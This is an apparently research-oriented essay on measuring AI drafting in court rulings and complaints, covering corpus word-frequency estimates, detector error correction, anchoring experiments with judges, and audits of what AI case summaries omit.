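Corpus methods estimate how much of a large collection of text came from a language model, without judging any single document. Liang describes one that relies on how often certain words occur. In the 2024 peer reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "intricate" about 11 times as likely. One such word in a review doesn't prove that a model wrote any of it, so the estimate comes from word frequencies across thousands of reviews.

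Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences written by judges and 21 of every 1,000 written by a language model about the same cases. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's rulings, a machine-written share of (3 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 10%, would produce that rate.

The full method uses many words at once. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a human-written sentence contains the set of words *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the same probability for a machine-written sentence. If a share α of all sentences is machine-written, the probability of *x* in the mixed corpus is

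(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*).

The researcher estimates *P* from texts that predate ChatGPT and *Q* from texts she generates with a language model. She then finds the value of α that makes the sentences in the new corpus most probable.

To validate the method, Liang and his collaborators mixed older human reviews with machine-written ones in known proportions. The method recovered the machine-written share with an error of less than 2.4%. Three detectors on the same task gave nearly the same estimate regardless of the true share. The corpus method also found no significant rise in AI use in reviews for the *Nature* journals after ChatGPT's release, so it does not detect AI use indiscriminately.

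Working with sentences suits judgments because a clerk is more likely to paste in a few paragraphs than an entire ruling. *Q* is hard to estimate because the researcher has to guess how clerks use the tool, and word frequencies may differ between models. If she asks one model for complete rulings when clerks mostly use another to tidy up their own paragraphs, her *Q* will describe a kind of text that is rare in the court's judgments.

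### Why legal prose is difficult

A ruling on summary judgment almost always contains a sentence saying that the moving party must show there is no genuine dispute about any material fact. A clerk would write it in nearly the same words as ChatGPT. *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are therefore almost equal for such a sentence, and it provides almost no information for estimating α or for a detector. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary by researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites this boilerplate and the narrow vocabulary of law as reasons why detectors do poorly on legal text. Commercial detectors' training data may also have included little legal writing.

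A low score on formulaic text is therefore ambiguous. Atkinson and O'Bryan found near-zero scores in 2021 for all ten of the government publications they studied, and signs of AI writing in four of them by 2026. Documents about AI in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, showed no sign of AI writing even in 2026. Their drafters may have avoided AI, or the stock phrasing of regulations may have hidden its use. Pangram partly funded the study, though the Federal Register result does little to promote its detector.

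Quotation is a further difficulty, because it lowers the share of a document that appears to be AI-written. According to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia usó un detector de IA* (2026), federal prosecutors in a Texas criminal case ran several defence briefs through the AI detector Pangram and attached the results to their own filing. The results were mixed, and the prosecutors argued that nearly all the text Pangram hadn't flagged was quotation from evidence, court documents and case law. One of the defence lawyers replied that the disputed passages were his own, with AI help and later review, and that Pangram identifies only patterns of style. Whoever was right, quotation affects estimates for rulings in the same way. If half of a 10,000-word ruling is quotation and AI wrote 2,000 of the other words, the AI share is 20% of the whole ruling but 40% of what chambers wrote.

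File format also affects detection, and many judgments exist only as PDFs, some of them scans. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical proofs and found that Pangram 4, using its own labels, caught only about 32% of the machine-written proofs in text extracted from PDFs. Extraction damages formulas more than legal prose, so the detection rate for judgments may well be higher. *SnapJudge* also warns that software for reading scanned pages can insert symbols typical of AI text into human writing, which could easily happen with an old typed judgment.

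Courts that work in other languages need to be even more careful. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages as AI-written. That detector ranked human text as more machine-like than machine text, so changing the cut-off could not have fixed it.

### Stanford's study of complaints in four courts

The most relevant attempt to deal with these problems is probably *Detection Objection*, a paper that Stanford researchers presented in November 2026. It studies complaints, the documents that plaintiffs file to open a lawsuit, rather than judgments. The complaints came from the county courts of Santa Clara and San Francisco in California and of Tulsa County and Oklahoma County in Oklahoma, according to *El 38% de las demandas civiles se escribe con IA*, an opinion column in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta.

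To test a detector, the researchers needed legal texts that they knew contained AI writing. They used filings with invented citations, where the mistakes were so bad that AI must have been involved, and added control documents to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. According to Stanford HAI, existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed on this benchmark or needed extensive tuning.

One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints from 2026, depending on its settings. A researcher who used only one of those settings could have reported that AI drafting was uncommon or that it was almost universal, and her readers could not have known that the setting had produced the finding.

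The researchers use a calibration method called ScoreMix, which estimates how many filings are more like those with invented citations than like those from before ChatGPT. In a simplified version, suppose that a detector gives high scores to 5% of the old filings, 85% of the filings with invented citations and 33% of this year's filings. If this year's filings are a mixture of the two kinds, the share of the AI kind is (33 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5), or 35%. A stricter cut-off would lower all three percentages but should leave the estimate roughly unchanged.

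The researchers used this method to estimate that AI-assisted drafting in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints they examined in 2026. La Gaceta reports 38% for Santa Clara and 36% for San Francisco, both excluding debt collection cases, which mostly use standard forms and showed almost no AI text.

The known AI filings are an unusual group because they come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Charlotin limits, with a few exceptions, to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Lawyers who check the citations in an AI draft and rewrite it will rarely appear there, and their text will look less like a machine's. ScoreMix probably misses many such users, which fits the researchers' description of their estimates as conservative.

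Cohen-Sasson (2026) also looks for AI text in complaints in *The New Pro Se*, a study of the rise in lawsuits without lawyers. *Pro Se Automation* applies a detector to a random sample of federal complaints, and the share flagged rises from near zero to more than 18% in 2026. Georgetown Law's critique of that study calls false positives a chronic problem with such software. The study answers this fairly well, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*. But old complaints can't show how much AI text the detector misses, so the objection that it also overlooks edited or mixed text still stands.

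A benchmark like PhantomDocket would be harder to build for judgments. A revised version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that had recorded 1,345 incidents of invented citations by April 2026, only 16 of which involved judges. The office that administers the federal courts doesn't keep a systematic count of its own, according to a letter from its director to Senator Grassley quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025).

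### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. The rulings it flags include some that really contain AI text and some false alarms. If *s* is the true share of rulings with AI text, then

flagged share = *s* × sensitivity + (1 − *s*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *s* gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

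Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12% of a court's recent rulings. The true share of rulings that used AI is then (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 11.7%. This is close to the flagged share because the missed rulings and the false alarms almost cancel out. If the specificity were 0.90, the true share would be about 2.9%, and most of the flagged rulings would be false alarms.

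| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true share | False alarms among the flagged rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 11.7% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0.97 | 13.4% | 22% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% | 81% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 3.3% | 81% |

Sensitivity makes little difference here, but a seven-point drop in specificity cuts the estimate by about three quarters. Most rulings are human-written, so even a small false positive rate produces many false positives. At a specificity of 0.88, the estimate would be zero because false positives alone could account for all the flags. A lower specificity would give a negative share, which is a sign that the error rates don't fit the court.

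The researcher also has to measure specificity precisely. If she tests the detector on 200 old opinions and it flags six, her best estimate is 0.97, but the true value could plausibly be between about 0.94 and 0.99. With sensitivity at 0.80, the corrected share could then be from about 8% to 14%. If she tests 2,000 old opinions and the detector flags 60, the range for the corrected share narrows to roughly 11% to 12.5%. Old opinions are usually cheap to obtain, so there is little reason to run a small test.

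The correction works for a group of rulings but can't show whether any particular ruling contains AI text. In the federal survey, 1.8% of judges reported drafting filed documents with AI. If the same share of rulings contained AI text, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 would flag 4.4% of all rulings, and two thirds of those flags would be wrong. A newspaper that published the list of flagged rulings would be wrongly accusing most of the chambers on it.

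### A procedure for judgments

The best baseline for a judge's recent rulings is the same judge's opinions from before 2022, because ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Judges differ in vocabulary, sentence length and use of stock phrases, and studies such as *The Law as Language* (2026) measure these differences by computer. A detector may therefore have a specificity of 0.99 for one judge and 0.92 for another. The researcher should compare rulings of the same type, such as summary judgment rulings from 2019 to 2021 with those from 2025 and 2026, and take both sets from the same source in the same file format.

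This baseline has two weaknesses. Many American judges get a new clerk every year or two, and the prose may change with the clerk. The researcher can check how much the scores varied from year to year before 2022, when chatbots can't have caused the variation, and treat only a larger change as a sign of AI. Old opinions have also been online for years, and a detector's developers may have used some of them as examples of human writing. The detector would then wrongly flag fewer opinions in the baseline than among new human-written rulings, and the corrected estimate would overstate AI use. If a few judges who write every word themselves will volunteer recent rulings, those would be a useful check.

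Before scoring anything, she should strip out quotations, citations, case captions, signature blocks and any paragraph the judge has used word for word in earlier opinions. She should do the same to the old opinions, since the gaps may affect the detectors' scores. Some short orders will have almost nothing left, and she should report how many she drops.

She then needs to look for text that came from the parties. Judges often copy from briefs, and in many American courts the winning side drafts a proposed order for the judge to sign. Saxena reports Judge Campos's account of a California trial judge who was reprimanded for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. According to Law360 Pulse's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*, AI helped produce 34% of the complaints that attorneys filed in Santa Clara in 2026. If attorneys there use AI about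 as often for proposed orders, a judge who has never used a chatbot may regularly sign text that AI helped write.

To find such passages, the researcher can compare each ruling with the briefs and proposed orders in its docket and mark every run of, say, ten or more identical words outside quotation marks. She can't simply discard the marked passages, because a match could mean either that the judge copied the brief or that the judge's own AI tool did. Judge Wingate wrote that his clerk had used Perplexity to synthesise information from the docket, and a tool that works from a party's brief may well repeat its wording. It is safest to report the AI share both with and without the matching passages. If a passage matches a brief and the detector also flags the brief, the AI text probably came from the party.

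To measure the detector's sensitivity, the researcher needs rulings that she knows contain AI text. A court that logs AI use can supply them, with the judges' permission. If none can, she can have several language models draft rulings from the files of old cases, then ask former clerks to edit the drafts as they would have in chambers. Using unedited drafts would make the detector look far more sensitive than it is on real rulings, so the corrected estimate of the share of rulings containing AI text would be too low.

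Finally, she should settle on the detector, its version and its cut-off before she sees any recent rulings, and then show how the estimate changes under other reasonable settings. An estimate from a single setting shouldn't persuade anyone, given Stanford's range of 10% to 98%.

### Drafting and influence

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a machine wrote the text, not whether AI affected the decision. If a judge decides a case and then has an AI tool draft the ruling, the text could be 90% machine-written even though AI had no effect on the outcome. Conversely, research with ChatGPT, like that done by Judge Neals's intern, can influence a decision even if a person writes every sentence of the ruling, and a detector would classify that ruling as human-written.

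The dispute over Wingate's order shows how hard it is to infer a judge's reasoning from the text of an order. The order, which temporarily blocked a Mississippi law on the teaching of diversity in public schools, contained AI errors. The district court maintained that they had not affected its core legal reasoning. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, recounts that a federal appeals court was unpersuaded. In October 2026 the appeals court threw out the later injunction and sent the case to another judge, writing that the district court, or perhaps "its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law.

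The appeals court could compare the order with the law and find the reasoning bad, but it could not compare the order with the one Wingate would have issued if his clerk had not used Perplexity.

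## Testing for anchoring in experiments with judges

Researchers can't rerun Wingate's case without Perplexity, but they can give a few hundred judges the same short invented case, or *vignette*, and randomly choose which of them also see a tool's figure or draft. Apart from luck, only the tool's output can then make the groups' decisions differ.

Researchers have run anchoring experiments on judges for more than twenty years. Most of the numbers they planted came from lawyers, parties or even dice, not from software. The results still give an idea of how large an effect to expect from an AI tool and which experimental designs leave room for doubt.

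### Judges and misleading numbers

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring, and found that all five affected their decisions. In the anchoring case, a delivery truck had badly injured the plaintiff, the defendant had admitted liability, and the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all denied the motion, which was frivolous. They then awarded an average of $882,000, which was 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who had not seen the motion. The $75,000 figure seems to have lowered the awards even though the judges had just rejected it.

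The same researchers went on to test other misleading numbers, and *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the series. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) compares results in dollars, months and interest rates by converting them to a common measure, *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual decisions. If judges' sentences in one case typically vary by 10 months around their average, a *d* of 0.40 means that the two groups' average sentences differ by 4 months.

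| Judges | Number that half of them saw | Result | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 federal magistrate judges | $75,000, in a frivolous motion | Average award of $882,000, against $1,249,000 without the number | 0.42 |
| 100 judges | A settlement demand of $175,000, which the rules of evidence told them to ignore | Lower awards | 0.58 |
| 75 judges | A settlement demand of $10 million, under the same rule | Higher awards | 0.86 |
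| 103 bankruptcy judges | A loan's original interest rate of 21%, which the Supreme Court had held irrelevant | A higher new interest rate | 0.37 |
| 82 administrative law judges | An award of $415,300 that the plaintiff had seen on a "court TV show" | Median award of $50,000, against $6,250 without the number | 0.69 |

Rachlinski and colleagues concede that all of these numbers could have given the judges useful information. A plaintiff who will settle for $175,000 may know that her case is weak, and even the frivolous motion might have suggested that the defendant thought the case was worth little. If so, some of the change in the judges' decisions was a reasonable response to evidence, although the law barred them from using some of that evidence.

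The German dice experiments became famous because a random number contains no information about the case. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked legal professionals to sentence a defendant in an invented case. In the first study, participants saw a sentencing demand from an irrelevant source. In the second, they learned that the demand was random. In the third, they threw dice themselves and then said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than the total. Higher numbers led to longer sentences in all three studies, with *d* between 0.71 and 0.83.

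The studies were small, with 42, 39 and 52 participants. If the true effect were 0.62, Bystranowski and colleagues' corrected average for experiments comparing a high number with a low one, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time. All three would detect it about one time in seven. The true effect may be unusually large, or the published studies may be the ones that happened to find an effect.

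No one appears to have directly replicated the dice study with judges. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of anchoring research in general, reports a large effect overall but a smaller effect, or none, for random numbers. Rachlinski and colleagues point out that judges may not have taken such an odd task seriously. The dice study is therefore weak evidence that judges follow numbers they know to be meaningless. This weakness matters less for AI, because a judge usually has some reason to think that a tool's figure means something.

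The evidence for anchoring in general is much stronger. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average *d* was 0.58 when researchers compared a group that saw a number with a group that saw none, and 0.91 when they compared a high number with a low one. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the averages to 0.40 and 0.62.

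Most of the participants were lay people. The 2,177 legal professionals, including 244 law students, showed slightly less anchoring than lay people. Their average effect was 0.49 against 0.64 in the first kind of experiment, and 0.84 against 0.94 in the second, but these differences could be due to chance. Legal training therefore offers at best modest protection. A researcher planning a study of judges should probably expect an effect of about 0.40. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability takes roughly 100 judges in each of two groups.

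### Weight of advice and the anchoring index

A *d* of 0.40 shows how far decisions moved relative to their usual spread. Two other measures are needed to show how far they moved towards the number the judges saw.

The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance between a judge's first view and the advice that the judge then moves:

weight of advice = (final decision − first view) ÷ (advice − first view).

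Suppose a judge first favours a sentence of 24 months, sees a tool recommend 36, and settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 24) ÷ (36 − 24), or 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who moves away from it scores below 0.

The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the judge's first view. A judge who moves from 35 months to 37 after advice of 36 scores 2, although the sentence barely changed. When the advice equals the first view, the score is undefined. Researchers can avoid most such cases by setting the advice at a fixed distance from each judge's first view, such as 50% higher. They should also report the spread of the scores, since an average of 0.5 could mean that every judge moved halfway to the tool's advice, or that half the judges adopted it and half ignored it.

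The *anchoring index* needs no first view. Researchers show one group of judges a low number and another a high one, then calculate

anchoring index = difference between the groups' average decisions ÷ difference between the two numbers.

If judges who see a recommendation of 12 months impose 20 months on average, and those who see 36 impose 29, the index is (29 − 20) ÷ (36 − 12), or 0.375. For every extra month the tool recommends, the average sentence rises by about 11 days.

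This result applies only to recommendations in roughly that range. Bystranowski and colleagues found the largest effects for medium-sized numbers, although the difference was not statistically significant, and each month of an absurd recommendation, such as 40 years, might change the sentence less than each month of a plausible one. The researcher also has to keep the units the same, because judges in one of Rachlinski and colleagues' experiments imposed shorter sentences when sentencing in months than when sentencing in years.

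Neither measure should be used to rank individual judges by how easily a tool sways them. A judge's score on one or two cases depends heavily on the case. The caution in the title of *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* is especially important if a court might use the scores in performance reviews.

### Good advice should move a judge

A weight of 0.5 on the advice is not by itself evidence of anchoring, because a judge who moves from 24 months to 30 may have learned something from the advice. A weight of 0 can be a sign of stubbornness.

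Statistics gives a benchmark for questions that have a correct answer. If the judge's and the tool's errors are independent, and neither is systematically too high or too low, the weight that produces the smallest average error is

best weight = (judge's typical error)² ÷ [(judge's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²].

If the judge and the tool are each typically wrong by 6 months, the best weight to give the tool is 36 ÷ (36 + 36), or 0.5, so a judge who moved halfway to the tool's figure weighted it correctly. If the tool is typically wrong by 12 months instead, the best weight falls to 36 ÷ (36 + 144), or 0.2, and the same judge gave the tool far too much influence.

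The benchmark is hard to apply to sentencing, where nobody knows the correct number of months, and to language models, whose errors may not be independent of the judge's. A tool that works from the same misleading police report as the judge is likely to make the same mistake, so the judge should give its agreement little weight in that case.

### Separating anchoring from learning

A researcher can separate the two by randomly varying the advice's quality, timing and stated source. The worker's age discrimination case is a convenient example if the judge has already found for her and only has to set the damages.

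The judge has to decide back pay, which has a correct answer, and compensation for emotional distress, which doesn't. The worker earned $4,000 a month and was out of work for 15 months, so the employer owes her $60,000 in back pay. The tool's memo proposes a figure for each amount. For a random half of the judges, the back pay figure is right, and for the other half the memo wrongly counts 21 months and proposes $84,000. Separately, the memo proposes either $20,000 or $80,000 for distress, with the same supporting reasons. Another group of judges gets the file without a memo.

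The back pay figure tests for automation bias, or blind reliance on the tool. Suppose that 70% of judges reach $60,000 without a memo, 90% with the correct memo, and only 50% with the wrong memo. A court can weigh the tool's benefit when it is right against its harm when it is wrong, once the court knows how often the tool makes such errors. If the experiment runs on a computer, it can also record whether each judge opened the payroll records, which would help distinguish judges who never checked from those who checked badly.

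The researcher uses the distress figure to test for anchoring. If the average award is $35,000 when the memo's figure is $20,000, and $50,000 when it is $80,000, the anchoring index is 0.25. The researcher can then check the distress awards of judges who caught the back pay error. These judges weren't relying on the memo blindly, so if their awards still follow its figure, they show anchoring without automation bias.

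Judges might reasonably treat the distress figure as information, since the tool may draw on what other courts award. To limit this, the researcher can give every judge the same list of awards in similar cases. She can also ask each judge to rate how badly the worker suffered. Bystranowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein in which larger demands raised awards without changing how severe participants thought the injury was. Those participants were undergraduates, but the same result with judges would suggest that the figure had changed the award without giving them any information about the harm.

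Next, the researcher varies when judges receive the memo. Some receive it with the file, and others read the file and record a provisional award before receiving the same memo. Both groups have the same information when they make their final decisions, so if the first group's awards are closer to the tool's figure, the memo's content can't explain the difference.

Even then, it may not be clear which group is weighing the memo wrongly. Judges who have written down a number may be reluctant to change it, so the second group might be giving the memo too little weight rather than the first giving it too much. If the judges who wrote down a wrong amount of back pay mostly correct it when the memo is right, that reluctance is unlikely to be the main explanation. A further group that records a provisional award and then decides without any memo would show how much awards change on a second reading.

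Finally, the researcher labels the same memo as the work of an AI tool, a law clerk or the worker's lawyer. Judges should discount the lawyer's version somewhat, because the lawyer has an interest in a high award. Comparing the AI and clerk versions addresses the objection by Schwartz and Rodriguez that judges have always had outside influences. If 30% of judges adopt the false $84,000 from the AI version and 18% adopt it from the clerk version, the AI label accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. If the shares are equal, the tool's memo is no more dangerous than a clerk's memo with the same mistake, though the tool may make such mistakes more or less often.

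False labels deceive the judges, who may resent it and refuse to take part in later studies. For the correct version of the text, at least, a researcher can avoid most of the deception by having a real clerk and a real lawyer review it and agree to put their names to it. For the version with errors, she can tell all participants in advance that some materials contain planted errors, but this will probably make them more careful than usual. Promising to explain everything afterwards is less honest but affects the results less.

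The full design has 2 versions of back pay, 2 of distress, 2 timings for the memo and 3 labels, which makes 24 combinations. Each comparison uses every judge who received a memo, so the design doesn't need a large group for each combination. If 240 judges receive a memo, only 10 see each combination, but 120 see the correct back pay and 120 see the wrong one. It would take far more judges to find out whether, for example, the AI label matters only when the memo comes first.

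A small court can have each judge decide several cases, with different combinations in each. The researcher then has to randomise the order, since judges in another of Rachlinski and colleagues' experiments imposed different sentences depending on which of two cases they saw first. She must also choose how often advice appears and how often it is wrong. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a model that assumes a judge becomes more responsive to algorithmic recommendations when more of her cases carry them. The assumption is plausible, and a researcher can test it by giving some judges advice in a third of their cases and others in all of them. Judges will soon learn to distrust a tool that is wrong half the time, even if the same tool might have misled them with an error rate of one in twenty.

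### Opposite drafts of one case

Most of what an AI assistant gives a judge is text, and researchers can't measure how many months or dollars a judge moved towards a text. But they can compare what judges decide after reading drafts that recommend opposite outcomes.

She starts with a case on which judges are closely divided. In the worker's case, she could use the employer's motion for summary judgment, adjusting the evidence in a pilot study until about half the judges would grant it without AI. She then has the tool write two drafts, one granting the motion and one denying it. Lawyers check that both are accurate, legally defensible, and about equally long and well written. Each judge receives the full file and one of the drafts, chosen at random.

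Suppose 62% of judges grant the motion after reading the draft that grants it, and 41% after reading the draft that denies it. At least 21 in every 100 judges would then have decided differently with the other draft. The true number could be higher, because a few judges may react against whatever draft they get. About 90 judges per draft would be enough to detect a difference of this size with 80% probability.

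Each draft may also have persuaded judges with good arguments they would not have thought of themselves. To separate this from anchoring, the researcher can give another group of judges both drafts in random order, and make sure they read the first before opening the second. These judges all see the same arguments, so if those who read the granting draft first still grant the motion more often, the order must have caused the difference.

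The researcher should compare the reasons judges give and the issues they raise as well as the outcomes, which would miss some of the influence on their own. Two judges may both deny the motion, but one sends the whole case to trial and the other narrows it to a single claim. Before the experiment, the researcher can list, say, twelve issues in the file, with four in both drafts, four only in the first and four only in the second. Afterwards, readers mark which of these issues each judge discusses, without knowing which draft the judge saw.

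Judges should list their decisive reasons on a separate page before they edit the draft. Otherwise, an issue may appear in the ruling only because nobody deleted the draft's paragraph about it. The draft may also affect the judges' reasons themselves. According to one leading theory of anchoring that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, people who consider whether a number might be right call to mind whatever supports it, and these thoughts influence their own answer. A draft that grants the motion could likewise bring the employer's arguments to mind first.

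The case materials could be modeled on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that researchers gave to 31 American federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) later reused this appeal. It had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. With about eight judges per version, the experiment with judges could reliably detect only very large effects.

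Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a language model, and found that precedent strongly affected its decision. They were testing the model as a judge, not as an adviser, but testing a tool directly is also useful when it advises judges. Experiments with opposite drafts measure how strongly a draft influences judges, but not which side the tool would favour on its own. A researcher can find that out by asking the tool to draft a ruling in the same case a hundred times and checking whether it grants the motion in 50 drafts or in 95. A tool that nearly always favours one side will shift a court's outcomes, while one that varies at random will make them less predictable.

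### Experiments with algorithmic advice

Very few experiments have tested software advice on judges. Most participants have been lay people who predict whether defendants will reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in 7% of cases. Advice can only change a prediction that it contradicts, so this could be a large share of the cases in which the algorithm disagreed with the participants. If it disagreed in a fifth of cases, for example, they changed their predictions in about a third of those.

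In another study in the same review, Green and Chen found that people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. The people with advice apparently gave it too little weight. The advice also affected predictions differently for high-risk black and white defendants.

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave 340 judges a sentencing vignette and randomly varied whether the defendant was poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. The risk assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one, a difference that an average over both defendants would have hidden.

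Judges seem more likely to have interpreted the score in light of the defendant's circumstances than to have simply anchored on it, because anchoring should have pulled both sentences in the same direction. The experiment varied whether judges saw a risk assessment, not whether it was accurate, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on the risk scores in use. They cite a study of sentencing in Virginia, in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This is some evidence against automation bias, though only for risk scores.

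No published vignette experiment appears to have tested how judges respond to advice from a language model yet. The largest study of judges with such a tool, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), is a field trial that randomised whether 1,559 Pakistani judges had access to an assistant, not the answers it gave them. Based on research on anchoring, a language model's figures would probably influence judges, but it is still unknown how much, or whether they would do so more than a clerk's figures. An experiment with a few hundred judges at a training conference could provide a first answer within a day.

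### Do vignettes resemble judging?

Judges often object that a vignette is nothing like a case. Nobody goes to prison or loses money, no lawyer points out that a figure is absurd, and the judge has perhaps ten minutes. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of the experimental evidence, Engel (2022) asks related questions, including whether procedural safeguards and deciding for other people change how judges behave.

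Several findings support the objection. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker or null effects when participants had incentives. In Bystranowski and colleagues' comparisons between people who saw a number and people who saw none, the effect was 0.55 for case descriptions of up to about 1,000 words and 0.43 for longer ones. It was also smaller when the other side offered a competing number (0.40, compared with 0.63 when it did not). Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of videotaped deliberations by real juries, which concluded that fears about the influence of lawyers' figures appeared overstated.

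Other findings suggest that anchoring is hard to reduce. In experiments that compared high and low numbers, longer descriptions made almost no difference, and a competing number did not reduce the effect. Asking the administrative law judges to explain their awards did not protect them from the television figure's influence. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated earlier experiments on general anchoring and found that neither mental load nor a warning changed the effect. If that holds for judges, more time to think or a training session on anchoring may not help much. Anchoring also seems to occur in real cases. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study which found that mistakes on Maryland sentencing forms produced wrong recommendations, and that judges' sentences followed them.

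Only vignettes hold the case constant, which is the best argument for using them. In real litigation, lawyers ask for more money when the injuries are worse, so high demands and high awards would go together even if no judge were anchored. Randomising which real cases get AI output removes this problem on average, but each case still has only one judge and one decision. It would also be unethical to give a judge a deliberately wrong memo in a case that could send someone to prison. In a vignette, a researcher can do this and see how a hundred judges respond to the same mistake.

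A vignette therefore measures how susceptible judges are to anchoring under particular conditions, not how many rulings a tool has changed in their court. Researchers can make those conditions more realistic by using the file of a closed case with names removed, giving judges two hours, playing a recording of both sides' arguments and requiring written reasons. They would learn even more by randomly assigning judges to either this version or the ten-minute one. If the anchoring index were 0.375 in the short version and 0.10 in the long one, the court would have good reason to think that time and argument reduce anchoring, and to worry about hearings with neither.

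## Testing for information asymmetry between tool, judge and parties

An anchoring experiment gives every judge the same facts, but in a working court a tool's summary may leave out facts the judge needs without anyone noticing. Information can be lost between the case file and what the tool shows the judge, between how the tool works and what the judge understands about it, and between what the court used and what the parties know. Each gap needs its own test, because a court can close one and leave another open. For example, a judge might publish every summary she reads without knowing that the tool tends to omit the defendant's evidence.

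### What the tool leaves out of the file

An *omission audit* compares a tool's summary of a case file with a list of what the file contains. The researcher draws a random sample of closed cases. For each case, two lawyers, one who usually acts for claimants and one who usually acts for defendants, read the whole file, list the material facts and arguments on each side, and mark any that could decide the case. They should finish before anyone runs the tool, because a lawyer who has read a fluent summary may not notice what it leaves out. The tool then summarises the file, and two coders mark each listed point as present, distorted or missing.

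Suppose 20 files yield 200 material points per side, and the summaries omit 20 of the claimants' points and 36 of the defendants'. The omission rates are 10% and 18%, so the tool appears to favour claimants by 8 percentage points. If omissions were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points. But if the tool leaves out a deposition, it leaves out every point in it. With ten points per side in each file, even a weak tendency for omissions to cluster (a correlation of 0.1) widens the margin to about 9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Using 40 files would reduce the margin to below 7 points.

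A real difference can still have an innocent cause. The defendants' missing points may have mattered less, which the researcher can check by comparing only the points that could decide a case. Their evidence may also have been harder for the tool to read. Rodriguez notes in *Judging AI* that many documents in the federal filing system are unsearchable because nobody has converted the scans to text. The researcher can convert the scans, change the order of the documents and run the tool again. To test Rodriguez's suspicion about the number of briefs, she can add two defence briefs that only repeat the first and see whether the summary shifts towards the defence.

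The wording of the request also affects what the tool gives the judge. Rodriguez's first request for a draft produced a dozen pages, only two or three of them relevant, with vague statements about the law's effect on the plaintiffs. His second produced specific evidence from the same record, such as a group that had cancelled its candidate forums. But it also asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the law had limited the plaintiffs' speech, so the tool could have left out contrary evidence and still followed the request. The one-sided wording did no harm because he had already ruled. A judge who sent the same request before ruling might mistake the answer for a balanced account. An audit should therefore use requests from the court's own logs and report results for neutral and one-sided requests separately.

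Some omissions come from the way a tool processes the file. For the first request, Merlin produced 1,685 summaries of the documents and wrote its answer from them, so the answer could not include any fact the summaries had left out.

Evidence from medicine suggests that another language model may not reliably find the omissions, though using one would cost less than paying lawyers to look. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs of automated checker on AI-written clinical notes, comparing faulty notes with clean versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Even for critical omissions, the best design scored only 0.68.

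A model trained to find omissions may do better. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) uses summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common to learn which sentences of a medical record they tend to include, then flags important sentences that an AI summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on language models throughout. A court could train a similar model on old rulings and their trial records. The model would probably miss the same kinds of information that the judges who wrote those rulings overlooked, so lawyers should still read a random sample of files in full.

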